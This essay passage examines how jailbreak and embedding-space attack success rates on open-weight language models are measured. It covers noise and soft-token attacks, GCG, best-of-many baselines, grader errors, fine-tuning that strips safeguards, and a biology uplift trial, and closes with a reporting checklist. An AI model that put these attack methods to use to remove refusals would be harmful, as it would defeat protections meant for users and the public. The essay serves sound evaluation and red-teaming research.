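Some requests that break a policy have little to do with dangerous capability. Dubey and colleagues developed an attack that adds random noise to the request's embeddings, and compared it with five others on JailbreakBench. Only the noise attack got Llama 3.1 8B to answer certain requests, including ones for a treatment plan for someone with AIDS, a guide to treating schizophrenia and a bot that recommends investments. A developer may have good reasons to want a model to refuse these requests. But the danger in medical advice is mostly that it might be wrong, whereas an answer to a weapons request would do more harm if it were more accurate.

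A policy failure rate should also be compared with a baseline that uses the same number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each of 160 unaltered requests from Llama 2 7B, with its word choices set to be very random. At least one answer passed the grader for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in the earlier study of the same requests scored 88%, with a different grader and about 50 tries. Most of that 88% may therefore be due to the number of tries rather than the jailbreak.

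There was a similar mismatch in a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B. One attack's score of 89% was based on the best of 392 answers per request, while GCG's 31% was based on a single answer.

### As a worst-case bound

A defender wants to know the worst that an attacker could make a model do. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, define the worst case as the largest change in a model's output that any permitted change to its input can cause. Nobody can calculate this exactly for a large model, but researchers can put limits on it:

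effect of the best known attack ≤ true worst case ≤ limit established by proof

Proofs of this kind are very hard to scale to language models, so defenders usually have only the lower limit. That limit is still useful because a single confirmed success disproves a claim that the model can't be broken.

The lower limit holds only if the successes are real. In the bread example, the researchers can conclude that an attacker can get compliance on at least 60% of the requests, but not that an attacker can get it on all of them. For correct recipes, the lower limit is 30%. As a precaution, a defender might reasonably treat all 100 requests as broken, even though the researchers haven't shown that they are.

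Once an attack succeeds 100% of the time, its success rate also stops distinguishing between models. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* compared defences and found that unrestricted embedding-space attacks succeeded against essentially all of them. It therefore limited the attacker to changing only some of the numbers in each embedding. On Gemma 2 9B, for example, a 3.125% limit let the attacker change 112 of the 3,584 numbers. These limits showed which defences held out longer.

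Dubey and colleagues' noise attack supports the same conclusion. It uses no gradients or target response, yet it eventually got a harmful answer to every request from all six models they tested, though seven of the requests to Qwen 2.5 1.5B took more than 20 tries and at least one took 160. If random noise can reach a 100% success rate, then a soft-token attack that does the same reveals little about the particular model, except that its refusals are as fragile as those of other models.

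### As an estimate of capability

Estimating capability depends on whether the model's responses are correct, which is what the usual measurements are weakest at assessing. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues place "incorrect but affirmative responses" in a grey area between refusal and explicit harm, which makes success hard to define. They suggest that researchers work more often on simpler problems with checkable results. For example, a developer could train a model to withhold a secret key unless it receives a hidden trigger, and researchers could then try to extract the key.

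This experiment would suit soft tokens well, provided the target response doesn't contain the key. Researchers can check the extracted key by exact match, so they need no grader, and the experiment produces nothing harmful. But reciting a key takes no reasoning. An attack might recover it perfectly and still ruin a ten-step procedure, so researchers would also need tests such as the school maths problems used to measure the jailbreak tax. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues acknowledge the broader objection that progress on simplified problems can create a false sense of security about real ones.

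### Errors in both directions

Graders that pass loops, digressions and confident falsehoods make a model look more capable than it is. A damaging attack can make it look less capable, by producing wrong answers when the model has the right ones stored. On 64 of the 65 unlearned models that Che and colleagues tested, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best of five text attacks. Getting only nonsense from an embedding-space attack is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

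Grading answers one at a time can also understate what an attacker gets. Wu and colleagues note that their grader doesn't test whether someone could combine partial information from several responses. A grader might fail each of twenty incomplete bread recipes, but a reader who knew which parts to trust could take the quantities from one and the baking time from another.

These errors won't reliably cancel out, and their size depends on details that papers often omit. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues scored more than five million answers with two popular graders, HarmBench's classifier and a version of StrongREJECT. Success rates differed between the two by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models. They also ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable software settings. The ASR ranged from 71% to 85%, and it dropped to 47% when they left out the system message,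 the standing instructions that precede a conversation.

A grader can distort a comparison between two models even if it is equally accurate on both. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half of all attacks succeed on each of two systems, and the grader is right 80% of the time on each. On one system, more of the grader's errors are failed attacks counted as successes, so the expected ASR is 60% for that system and 46% for the other. The systems would appear to differ in safety, although only the pattern of grading errors differs.

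Small samples add more uncertainty. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues calculate that 75 successes in 150 requests give a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 58%. They accept that a small test is good enough when the effect is large, as it is between a model that nearly always refuses and one that nearly always complies. Estimates of correctness tend to fall in the middle of the range, where precision matters more. In the bread example, 30 correct recipes out of 100 give an interval of roughly 21% to 40%.

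### Why this matters for open-weight models

A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen requests and answers, watch for misuse and withdraw the model if it causes problems. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that these safeguards don't work reliably once anyone can download the weights, because users can switch off any filter that comes with the model and nobody can recall the copies. OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

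That leaves the model's own training, and embedding-space attacks easily show how little protection its refusals give. But someone with bad intentions doesn't need soft tokens. Casper and colleagues note that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. A developer deciding whether to release a model would be sensible to assume that users can remove the refusals, whatever ASR a particular attack achieves. The risk then depends on what the model can do without refusals.

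Developers can measure dangerous capability directly. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends treating capability tests under adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before release. It cites research that adapted open-weight models for misuse in biology and cybersecurity, then compared them with other open and closed models to estimate how much risk a release would add. Developers haven't always done this. According to Che and colleagues, the safety testing Meta reported doing before it released Llama 2 and Llama 3 didn't include attacks on the models' internals.

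Researchers have tested soft tokens mostly on small models, and even Dubey and colleagues' October 2026 tests went no higher than 9 billion parameters. Judging by its name, gpt-oss-120b is about 13 times that size, and the strongest open-weight models of late 2026 are larger still and far more capable. Attackers can probably remove refusals from these models too, since Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards.

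Findings about wrong answers are much less likely to carry over to stronger models. When a 7B model from 2023 gets a technical answer wrong under attack, it may have lacked the knowledge to answer correctly in the first place. A stronger model has more knowledge, so it can lose some accuracy and still be useful. When Zhu and colleagues tested jailbreaks on Claude models, Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort had a higher average score with jailbreaks than Sonnet 4.5 had without them on all five benchmarks. Those were text attacks on closed models, so the result is only suggestive for soft tokens. But it's a good reason not to be reassured by the errors of small models. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months. If that gap still holds, the best open-weight models in late 2026 are about as capable as the leading closed models of early 2026.

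### From correct text to practical help

Even a correct and complete answer may not let someone do anything they couldn't do before. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on this. It reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, who worked alone for eight weeks in mid-2025 on tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave 76 participants the internet without AI tools, and the other 77 the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off.

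The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), and the difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did better on growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but that gap narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by a larger share of the AI group. After pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with anything from a modest hindrance to a substantial benefit.

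The trial doesn't cleanly separate correct text from practical skill, because some of the text was wrong. In the DNA assembly task, the models' answers often included incorrect sequences and materials, and novices were poorly equipped to notice. Text alone also seemed to have limits. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and Hong and colleagues suggest that watching a demonstration may teach manual technique better than reading about it.

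The result offers little reassurance about current models. The researchers planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The participants were novices with four hours of training in using AI, and an experienced biologist might get much more from the same answers. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as an estimate of worst-case risk, and models have improved a great deal since mid-2025.

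The trial's comparison group is its most useful feature for assessing embedding-space attacks. A correct answer from an attacked model adds nothing if the same person would have found it online, and grading the answer can't show whether they would have. The models in the trial answered without an attack. A version that needed soft tokens to answer, and lost accuracy as a result, would presumably have helped less.

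### What a paper should report

Researchers who show only that graders flagged the answers can still claim that an attack removes refusals, if they have checked the grader. To claim that it exposed a dangerous capability, they should report at least the following:

1. **The attack and model.** This includes the target response, the attack's strength, the model's version and settings, and whether any part of the answer appeared in the target.
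2. **One answer per request.** The researchers should choose in advance which output to grade and let the model finish writing it. They can add a best-of-many score if they give the number of tries.
3. **The result without an attack.** The model should get the same requests and the same number of tries.
4. **The grader's error rates on these outputs.** Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues recommend using more than one grader and checking about 100 answers by hand. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend separate error rates for each model and attack.
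5. **Correctness and completeness.** Experts or an answer key should cover the whole answer, and the paper should give the number of correct answers out of all requests, with a confidence interval.
6. **A control for leaked answers.** The questions should be new to the optimiser, and a model without the knowledge should face the same attack.
7. **The same model's accuracy without refusals.** A version from before refusal training would do, or one fine-tuned to comply, tested on the same questions.

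To show that the answers would help someone cause harm, a study must also measure how well comparable people do with a search engine and the models already available.
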